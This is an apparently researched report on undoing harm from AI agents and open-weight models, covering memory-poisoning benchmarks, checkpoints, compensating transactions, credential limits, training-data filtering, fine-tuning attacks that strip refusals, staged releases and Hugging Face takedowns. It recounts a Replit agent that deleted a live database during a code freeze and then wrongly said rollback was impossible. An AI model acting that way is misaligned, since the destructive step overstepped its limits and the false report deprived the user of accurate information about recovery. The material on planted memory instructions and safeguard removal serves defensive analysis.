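Once the firm finds the bad note, it has to remove it without damaging the rest. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can do this themselves. Its 310 cases concern notes planted by an attacker, but the mistakes resemble ordinary office errors. In one example, an agent reads a supplier's payment instructions that are valid until the end of June, saves them without the end date, and in July pays an invoice to an obsolete account. After an agent had stored such a note, the researchers gave it a general clean-up request that did not identify the bad entry. On average, agents removed or neutralised the bad note in 86.3% of cases, but they often damaged or deleted good notes too, and they fixed the bad note while leaving the good ones intact in only 56.1%. The average covers a range from 21% to 93%, depending on the combination of model, agent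 software and memory system. A firm that already knows which note is wrong should do better.

The furniture maker could instead restore a copy of the memory from day 11. That would remove the note, but also 29 days of useful records, including what the agent has already bought. The restored agent may see low stock, find no trace of an order and buy the same timber again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and permissions, describes a related hazard. An agent restarted from a saved state tends to word its requests slightly differently, so outside services treat them as new and may process the same payment twice.

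Better labels would make the choice less crude. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) proposes that agents label, quarantine or expire new notes before reusing them. If each note also recorded which model version wrote it, the firm could set aside all the faulty version's notes and review them one by one. Ding and colleagues want every action linked to the records that justified it, which would let the firm list the orders that followed from the note of day 12. Very little of this exists yet. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

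### Checkpoints and the Replit deletion

A system can undo some of an agent's actions exactly, usually by returning to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of files, a database or a conversation.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX*, an early design for language-model agents, that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check its code beforehand, but that letting an agent act first is safe only if someone can undo the action or limit the damage. GoEX can hold a database change open until the user confirms it, and it uses Git to keep earlier versions of files. For other services, the developer can supply pairs of actions and reversals, or a language model can propose a reversal, which may be wrong.

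For actions that can't be reversed, such as an email sent some time ago, GoEX falls back on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement. The user might let the agent read email but not send it, or give it only the credentials the current task needs. These limits have to be in place before anything goes wrong.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested a system that saves an agent's files and working context together at every decision. They restarted each of 50 stuck engineering runs from the same point, with and without the option to return to an earlier checkpoint. Agents with that option finished 30% of the tasks, against 8% for agents that could only carry on. In a separate test on 82 tasks, the full system succeeded 87.8% of the time. Success fell to 43.9% when the system restored the context but not the files, and to 65.9% when it restored the files but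 left the failed attempt in the context. Returning only part of an agent to an earlier state can therefore make it much less likely to succeed, and a developer that rolls back only the weights restores neither the files nor the context.

AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder. It cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services.

In July 2025, whether a deleted database could be recovered depended on where such a boundary lay. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been building an app for nine days on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the live database of executive contacts. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. LatestLY reproduces the posts in which Lemkin says he was told that all versions of the database were gone, and then says that the rollback had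 worked after all.

The data was therefore recoverable, although accounts differ on who recovered it. Fortune (2025) writes that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback covering database changes and the agent's conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to Fortune, announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

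Recovery was possible because Replit's platform hosted the database and had kept earlier versions that the agent had not destroyed. The agent's account of what it had done was wrong, and a user who believed it might have given up. The furniture maker should likewise get its list of orders from the suppliers and the bank, not from the agent, but restoring a checkpoint on its own computers will not cancel those orders.

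### Orders that someone has to cancel

Database engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Some transactions take too long for the database to make others wait until they finish. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a "saga" of shorter steps, T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. Each step has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, that makes up for it. If the process fails after step Tj, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cj back to C1.

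In a timber purchase, T1 might be placing the order, T2 paying the deposit and T3 booking the lorry. If the firm abandons the purchase after all three, it cancels the lorry, asks for the deposit back and then cancels the order. This differs from restoring a checkpoint because other people can see and act on each step as soon as it takes effect. The supplier may already have cut the timber or turned away another buyer. Compensation aims for a state that everyone can accept. Reaching that state may cost money, and it will not be the same as the state before the order.

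Several projects have adapted the idea to agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) has developers specify which tool reverses which, for example that cancelling a flight reverses booking one. *SagaLLM* (2025) also records the inputs, the context and the dependencies between steps, so that it can compensate in a sensible order even if the original agent is no longer available. That would help the furniture maker, whose restored model knows only what the records contain about the past 40 days. But these methods work only if somebody has set them up in advance. *Agent libOS* (2026), which reviews such systems, notes that their guarantees for outside effects depend on specific mechanisms, such as a compensating action or a service that recognises repeated requests.

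Suppose that of the 22 split orders, ten have not shipped and the suppliers agree to cancel them. Eight have arrived and the firm needs the goods, so a manager approves them after the fact. The firm can return the other four, worth €9,000 each, for a 15% fee, or €5,400 in total. The second agent is still reordering timber every week. It has its own memory and login and may run on a different developer's model, in which case the rollback did not affect it, and the firm must find it and stop it separately. The haulier's agent belongs to another company, so the firm can only ask that company to cancel the bookings.

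Could the restored agent do this clean-up itself? The available tests suggest that it would need close supervision.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested what agents do when an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. A rollback in the middle of an order could leave the restored agent similarly unsure whether the order had gone through. In the main study, agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered correctly in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that just tried again caused duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials.

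A good remedy, if the receiving service supports it, is for the agent to attach a unique label to each request, so that a service that receives the same label twice carries out the action only once. For a simulated wire transfer, this raised correct recovery from 65% to 100%. Across all the tasks, correct recovery reached only 53.5%, since most of the simulated services did not check labels. The main study used two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so stronger agents may make fewer of these mistakes. However, the gap between normal work and recovery also appeared in commercial models that the team tested later.

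*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can recover from mistakes made earlier in a task. Agents took over 619 failed runs on office-style computer tasks, up to 25 steps after the decisive mistake, with the earlier history presented as their own and no warning of the error. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any takeover point, and the best completion rate was 25.5%, even when one success in three attempts was enough. Skill at ordinary tasks was a poor guide to how well an agent noticed errors. Kimi K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

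The furniture maker can tell its agent about the split orders, an advantage Hu and colleagues deliberately withheld, but it cannot warn the agent about mistakes nobody has found yet.

### Replacing the model inside an agent

A developer might cut off a model completely, or bar one user from it, instead of returning customers to an older model. It might expect this to stop the agents that rely on the model, but if an agent's owner can switch to another model, losing access may only interrupt the agent.

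OpenClaw, an agent framework that people run on their own computers, is the main example in 2026. Users can configure it to use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others (*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, 2026). It stores its settings, session state, conversations and logs locally (*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, 2026). It keeps its lasting instructions and memory in editable text files, such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, which it reloads at every start (*ZoneClaw*, 2026). It also has a loop for running autonomously and a gateway for selecting models (*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, 2026).

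If the furniture maker's agent runs on OpenClaw and the developer cuts off access to the model, the agent's next request fails. The owner then enters another provider's key and restarts the agent. The new model reads the same files, including the note from day 12, and uses the same logins to continue the same tasks. If the owner switches to an open-weight model on the firm's own machine, no model provider can cut the agent off.

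Substitution is often what a careful user should do. Notion moved its customers' agents to an older Claude model when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Changing models removes a fault in the weights, but it is not enough when the harmful instruction is in the agent's memory or when the owner wants the harm. Chen and colleagues ran OpenClaw's built-in memory with three models, and none of them made the agent safe. Planted instructions led to a harmful result in 59% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 57% with GPT-5.5 and 41% with MiniMax-M3.

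A cut-off can still hinder a malicious owner, because the replacement model may be less capable, refuse the task or need new instructions before it works properly. How long this delays the owner depends mainly on how good the alternatives are. If several models can do the task, the developer of any one of them has little power to stop it.

### Identifiers, expiring credentials and stop channels

Whichever model the furniture maker's agent runs on, it still has to deal with suppliers, a bank and an email provider, all of which can impose their own limits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes what such outside controls might look like. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trials, but several of its proposals address the layers that a rollback misses.

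One is an agent identifier, a unique label for a particular running agent, which could also point to the person or company responsible for it. It could link an agent's helpers to the agent that created them, so the furniture maker's suppliers could find all the orders from the agent and its timber-buying assistant. The label might carry certificates, for instance about which tools the agent can use or how much human oversight it has. The issuer could revoke a certificate if someone discovered a fault.

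Identifiers help only if other parties ask for them, and attackers could steal them. With certificates, the supplier also needs to know that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with, and Chan and colleagues list how to establish this as an open question. An owner who had secretly changed the model on a private machine could keep showing the old certificate.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace agents that were never registered. It uses canaries, distinctive content that an agent picks up as it works, so that the company hosting the model can identify the session and account behind it. This doesn't work for agents that people run locally, because no company hosts the model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no intermediary can monitor such agents. They suggest relying on incident reports from whoever deals with them, though a victim may have little to report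 if the agent is anonymous.

Expiring credentials look more dependable, since the service that accepts a credential can refuse it without knowing which model sent the request. Suppose the furniture maker's bank issues a payment key that expires every seven days unless a manager renews it, and caps spending at €10,000 a day. Even if everyone lost control of the agent just after a renewal, it could spend no more than €70,000 with that key. The daily cap would also have exposed the split orders sooner than the limit on each order did, because splitting a purchase does not reduce the day's total. The bank enforces both limits on its own computers. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in OpenClaw, an approval step that holds risky actions until a person agrees. Because that step runs on the owner's machine, it protects careful owners but does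 much less to restrain malicious ones.

The €70,000 limit depends on a person deciding whether to renew the key. If software renews it automatically, expiry has no effect. Keys that the agent has passed on or obtained elsewhere need their own limits, and a key's expiry does not cancel orders the agent signed while the key was valid. Ding and colleagues found almost no work on retiring an agent's credentials after the permission behind them lapses, or on tracing which credential allowed which action. Limiting credentials also does little to restrain an agent that needs no account, such as one that searches public websites for security flaws.

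Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which are interfaces that a service provides only for agents. A supplier that noticed many faulty orders could close its agent channel and keep serving human customers. To attract agents, the channel could offer faster or simpler access than the ordinary website, but Chan and colleagues thought this incentive might not last because agents were getting better at using pages designed for people. If the furniture maker's agent orders through the same web page as everyone else, closing the agent channel will not stop it.

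## Can protection be built in or tested before the weights are published?

A developer cannot recall or correct published weights, so any protection it wants every user to have must be built in and tested before publication.

Tse and colleagues therefore want stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If a hosted model is somewhat more dangerous than its tests suggested, filters and account checks remove part of the extra risk. An open-weight model with the same ability lacks that protection, so its developer should become cautious at a lower level of capability.

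*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, rates two methods as the most important: choosing training data so that the model never learns dangerous material, and giving auditors full access so that they can measure what a modified version could do. These ratings are the best guesses of the institute's own researchers, and the institute had helped develop a leading example of the first method.

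### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes a very large amount of text. Later training can teach it to refuse to answer questions about dangerous viruses, but the facts usually remain in the weights, and a modest amount of further training can make the model provide them again. Data filtering removes the relevant documents before pretraining starts, so anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to teach it from scratch.

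*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough public tests of this idea. (Kyle O'Brien is not the O'Brien who led *Deployment corrections*.) The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), using the full dataset for some models and a filtered version for others.

The filter first searched each document for a list of biological terms. More than 90% were not flagged and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then identified which of the flagged documents actually dealt with dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

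To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons research but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

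The researchers then trained the models further on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Those defences also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Filtering could therefore survive a company's ordinary fine-tuning.

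Ten thousand steps is still not much training, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material. The dataset and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require scarcer expertise. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, are less sure that the difficulty of getting this material would delay attackers for long.

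The missing knowledge can also come from outside the model. In an "open-book" test, the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, and the filtered models answered well. An agent with a search tool could find such passages. Adding circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely stopped the models from using the passage. But none of the defences they tested held when the researchers combined further training with an open book.

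O'Brien and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a person who can find the passage can read it without a model's help. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model has to find 50 papers, reconcile them and work out why an experiment failed. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would remain a worse assistant even with a search engine, but to their knowledge nobody had tested this directly in large models.

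It is also unclear whether the findings of *Deep Ignorance* apply to much larger models. Inkling has about 140 times as many parameters as the models in that paper, which were not trained in conversation or tool use. Thinking Machines' account of its approach to release, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, describes filtering as promising but warns that a capable model may be able to work out what the filter removed.

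The evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performs similarly on general tests but whose data had not gone through the same reduction. After the team trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

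This doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*. If ten documents explain the same procedure, halving the dataset may leave five, and a model may learn the procedure just as well from those. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every such document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. Their comparison was also cleaner, because their models differed only in the data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how developers do it. They also conclude that outsiders can seldom judge a developer's filtering, because developers rarely publish how much they removed.

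Filtering training data seems suited to removing precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and found that the filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to later fine-tuning. They suspect that removing examples achieves little here because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. For the same reason, filtering may do little to stop a model from pursuing unintended aims.

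### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering for cyber skills

Hacking is another hard case, because a programmer needs much the same knowledge to fix a security flaw as to exploit it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, ran into this problem with that model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which summarises the company's launch post, reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot increased the training that follows pretraining, although the company had not set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material mixed into the general data of an intermediate training stage, and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model practises tasks and is trained to favour the attempts that succeed.

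Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages of training for the version whose weights it intended to publish, but kept the general coding tasks. It then had the model attack recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The released version succeeded on 81.0% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

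The older Kimi K3 had scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor with the removal, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without it. General coding practice, which Moonshot kept, probably teaches a model most of what it needs to write an attack. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the removal, which developers rarely do, but the test is the company's own.

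Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to advance what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro was behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. It did not promise that the model would be harmless. The proprietary models, however, have accounts, classifiers and a developer that can restrict them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A somewhat weaker model without these controls could still be more useful to a criminal.

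### Training a model to resist modification

A developer can also try to protect a finished model with a durable safeguard, a protection in the weights meant to survive later modification. One approach is to simulate an attacker during training by repeatedly fine-tuning the model towards harmful behaviour and adjusting the weights so that such fine-tuning works less well. A second group of methods, which includes circuit breaking, disrupts the internal activity associated with a harmful topic.

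Defences against hostile fine-tuning have looked weaker when people other than their inventors attacked them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to remain robust under the attacks it covered, and later papers often reported defences that withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues looked at independent tests. To the best of their knowledge, the most resistant methods in those tests lasted only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens.

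Both sets of results can be honestly reported, because the inventors of a defence test it against attacks they have thought of, usually with settings they have chosen, and a different attack or setting may break it. Defences probably also break for a deeper reason. Earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that fine-tuning typically leaves a model's existing abilities intact and adds a thin layer of new behaviour on top. If the dangerous knowledge is still there, an attacker only has to get past that layer.

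At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes on the same two processors. So a defence of this kind might stop someone who is merely curious but would hardly slow a competent attacker. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left the 2024 method out of their comparison partly for that reason and partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

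They also tried teaching their models false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because even false documents made the models more familiar with the subject.

The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* deserves some of the same caution because it comes from the team that built the models. O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover. Their result is still more credible than most because they ran longer attacks than the earlier work they reviewed and released the models for others to attack.

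### Hardware and cryptographic locks

A lock would let the developer keep control over who can run the model without changing the model's abilities. Casper and colleagues discuss several designs, but none is ready for a large open-weight model.

A hardware lock would let the model run only on certified machines with secure chips that can prove their identity, even though the model's files were public. Users would need specialised hardware that many smaller organisations could not afford, and the system would have to keep up with constantly changing software. It would also have to resist every attempt to extract the unlocked weights, since a single success would produce a copy that runs anywhere.

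A cryptographic lock could use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A hospital that downloaded a model locked this way would run it on its own computer, but only the developer could encrypt a question so that the model could process it. The hospital would have to contact the developer each time, and the developer could refuse. Homomorphic encryption takes so much computation that current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Inkling has at least ten thousand times as many.

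A simpler arrangement is to split the model, so that users download most of it and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its own server. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, which makes the model slow. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers or train substitutes for them. This is easy when the hidden part is small, but researchers do not yet know how the difficulty grows with the size of the model.

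If a lock required a connection to the developer's server, the developer could almost recall the model, because switching the server off would disable every copy. But the lock would also remove much of what people want from open weights, including being able to run a model privately, offline and for as long as they like. Casper and colleagues therefore treat these designs as possible intermediate steps before full publication, and expect hardware locks and encryption to be useful for safety only in niche cases.

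### Testing the versions that others could make

None of these protections is certain to last, so a developer also needs to know what its model could do without them. The ordinary approach, testing the model as shipped, can be badly misleading for an open-weight model. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about planning biological attacks because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it further, it scored above human experts.

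*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety test applies to one set of weights. A model that passes can have derivatives that would fail, and nobody is obliged to test those derivatives before people use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning.

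Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous the larger gpt-oss model could become in an attacker's hands. They imagined a group with strong technical skills, its own specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its abilities. They trained others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking, and gave the biology version a web browser.

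OpenAI tested whether the modified gpt-oss reached the capability level it calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 to be below this level. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the team's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and was weaker than o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified versions did not reach High in either field.

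The team also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the modified version of gpt-oss averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models for harm, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI cited these results as one reason for publishing the weights.

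This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it becomes less reliable over time. It shows what OpenAI could get out of the model in the summer of 2025, and attackers can apply newer techniques to the same weights. Comparison with existing models has a further weakness. If each release is allowed to be slightly more capable than the last, the standard rises every time, and many small increases could add up to a level of capability that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

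Few developers have done even this much. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that most existing evaluation practice was designed for hosted models, and proposed four approaches suited to open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that one family met all four standards and most met none.

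Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through its tests on weapons and hacking. It found that they gave no new help compared with existing open-weight models. As Thinking Machines describes it, this test was narrower than OpenAI's, because removing refusals only reveals what a model can already do, while OpenAI also tried to teach its model to do more. Thinking Machines reports the results without scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the comparisons were.

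### Reversible steps before an irreversible one

Laboratory tests cannot cover everything that millions of users will try. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides after each one whether to continue. The developer can reverse every step except the last. The stages below follow the account by Thinking Machines, which does not treat them as a fixed sequence.

| Stage | What it could reveal | What the developer can do if the result is bad |
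|---|---|---|
| Full access for vetted researchers, under controlled conditions | Dangerous skills, including those of modified versions | Retrain the model or cancel the release |
| Hosted access for vetted defenders | Which real software flaws the model can find | Delay wider access while the defenders fix them |
| Hosted access for the public | Unexpected uses, jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Restrict the model or roll it back |
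| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers can train the model to do | Close accounts or end the service |
| Published weights | How people use the model without the developer's controls, so far as anyone can observe it | Stop supplying the files |

Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to full publication. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using it as a trial should normally leave the training data unrestricted, to see what people would do with the open model. This makes the trial more realistic, but the developer has to tolerate some misuse in order to observe it.

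A short public stage is unlikely to expose rare misuse. Suppose one conversation in ten million is a serious attempt to cause harm, the host's monitors notice one such attempt in five, and users hold 20 million conversations in two weeks. The expected number of detections is 0.4, and the chance of detecting nothing is e^−0.4, or about 67%. A malicious user who knows the weights will be out in two weeks also has good reason to wait. The public stage is better at finding common faults, such as a jailbreak that thousands of people discover or the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to roll back GPT-4o.

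Outside experts can learn more in a short time. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights later. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* already cited an independent British test that found the model's cyber abilities far behind those of the leading models. NIST, the US standards agency, published more detailed results from British and American government testers. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A developer that gets such results before publishing the weights learns that the model is behind the leaders and that its refusals would not protect anyone, even before the model is modified.

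Such evidence can stop publication only if the developer will act on it. The 2026 releases suggest that developers will delay a release briefly, but give little sign of what would make a developer cancel one.

Z.AI, the co-author of the November framework, launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August but held back the weights. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first, according to KIberblick's German report *GLM-5.3* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick writes that an announced date had passed by then, but TMTPost reported on launch day, in the Chinese news item *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3，拥有更强编程能力*, that the weights would follow in two weeks, as they did.

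GLM-5.3 was considerably capable at finding and exploiting software flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests finding them, it scored 84.5, slightly ahead of the 83.8 that Z.AI's own table gives for Fable 5. These scores compare GLM-5.3 with other models, so they do not measure what the two weeks of hardening changed. According to TMTPost, both GLM models have the same base, so the improvement came from later training. Two weeks is long enough to add refusals, which users can remove, but probably too short to repeat that training without the material that taught the model to attack software.

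A dangerous test result did delay publication in this case. The two-week delay also gave defenders some time to prepare, though not much compared with the lag between closed and open-weight models. That June, UK AISI found that the best open-weight model was about four months behind closed ones on narrow cyber tasks. But the company had announced the length of the delay at the outset, so it is hard to tell whether any finding during those two weeks could have made it withhold the weights.

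Moonshot did the main work on Kimi K3.1 Pro before the first stage of release, by removing the security data. It opened hosted access in late October, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported on 24 October that it planned to publish the weights. Moonshot promised them by 4 November in its launch post and met that date. Eleven days gave the company some chance to notice an obvious fault, but gave outsiders little time to check its claims. Maier observed during that period that nobody outside could yet verify the figures. Moonshot could have broken its promise if something alarming had turned up, with some damage to its reputation. But by publishing the 81% score at launch, it had already shown that it considered this level of skill acceptable in an open model.

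Inkling had the most outside testing of the three before publication. Thinking Machines gave early access to four organisations. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. None found that the model would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The tests came early enough to stop publication, and a worse result might well have done so. The company's standard was whether the release would add material risk to what people could already download.

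That standard leaves a lot to judgement because "material" has no numerical threshold. OpenAI's standard for gpt-oss was somewhat firmer, because the High level existed before the test and a modified version that reached it would have been difficult to dismiss. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should halt a release. It plans to publish stop conditions as it learns from Inkling, whose weights have been public since July, and from later models.

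## Who can still limit the use of a published model?

A developer that has published a model's weights depends on other companies to limit what people do with them. Suppose a clinic finds a model on Hugging Face, rents servers from Amazon to run it and offers it to patients through an app in Apple's store. All three companies can stop serving the clinic, but none of them can disable a copy on someone else's computer.

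Tse and colleagues say that after a model is published, the main parties who can still limit its use are distribution platforms and the organisations that deploy it. Policy debates usually concentrate on the developer and overlook these other parties, according to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI ran with GitHub in 2024.

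| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse | Where a user can go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution platform | Uploaded files, their descriptions, accounts and download counts | To store or list a file | Another platform, a torrent or a copy from a friend |
| Host that runs the model for customers | Accounts, requests and answers | A model, a customer or a single request | Another host, rented servers or a local copy |
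| Cloud company that rents out servers | Who pays, for how much hardware and for how long | An account or a large order | Another cloud company, or hardware of their own |
| Chip supplier | Its direct buyers | Future sales | Rented, second-hand or older chips |
| App store | The app and its developer | To list the app | A website, or software from outside the store |
| Organisation that deploys the model | Use within its own systems | A model, a use or a user within those systems | A personal device or a public service |

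Hosts and deploying organisations have the most precise control because they can see individual requests. A host can block a request for malware and still answer the same customer's next question, whereas a platform can only keep or remove the whole model file. Partnership on AI notes that hosts can monitor use much as application developers do.

Employers have most of the same powers over the models their staff use at work as OpenAI has over ChatGPT. If a clinic learns of a fault in its model, for example, it can install the corrected version for all its staff, forbid the model's use for prescriptions and check the logs for bad advice. But it can't stop a doctor from using the old version on a phone, and an organisation that wants to misuse the model won't restrict its own use.

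App stores have cruder control over model use. Reviewers examine the app, but it may download its weights after installation or send requests to a remote server, so they may not know which model it will use later. If a store removes a clinic's app, the clinic can offer the same service on a website.

These controls can still work together, since one company may stop someone who gets past another. Partnership on AI gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. A developer can screen the training data, a platform can remove models tailored to such images, an app can let victims report them, and a social network can limit their spread.

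### Removals from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Abliteration removes the small part of a model that determines whether it refuses a request.

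The uploader, who uses the name Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the platform in November. Its name was the same but without the words about offensive cyber. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and Audnai says the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader described their version of GLM-5.3 as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

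In July the platform had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Casper and colleagues write that platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, partly because there are so many to test. The wording of the policy makes this harder because it depends on what a model is designed to do, and a model without refusals could serve a security tester, a novelist or an extortionist. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, says it just turns a model into "an answering machine". If a platform relies on labels, an uploader can avoid the rule by changing the label.

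Even if Hugging Face removed every stripped version of GLM-5.3, anyone with the original and a tool like Heretic could make a new one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can do this, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished product to everyone. This is a reasonable case for removal, because many people who would download a stripped model would not make one. Stopping some of them is worthwhile because of the model's abilities. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

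In late November, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face and found five that hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote access to the victim's computer. Two of the five had been uploaded only days before the scan. Hugging Face disabled all five, but by then people had downloaded them 2,428 times, and one copy was still available through Ollama, as Faisal reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

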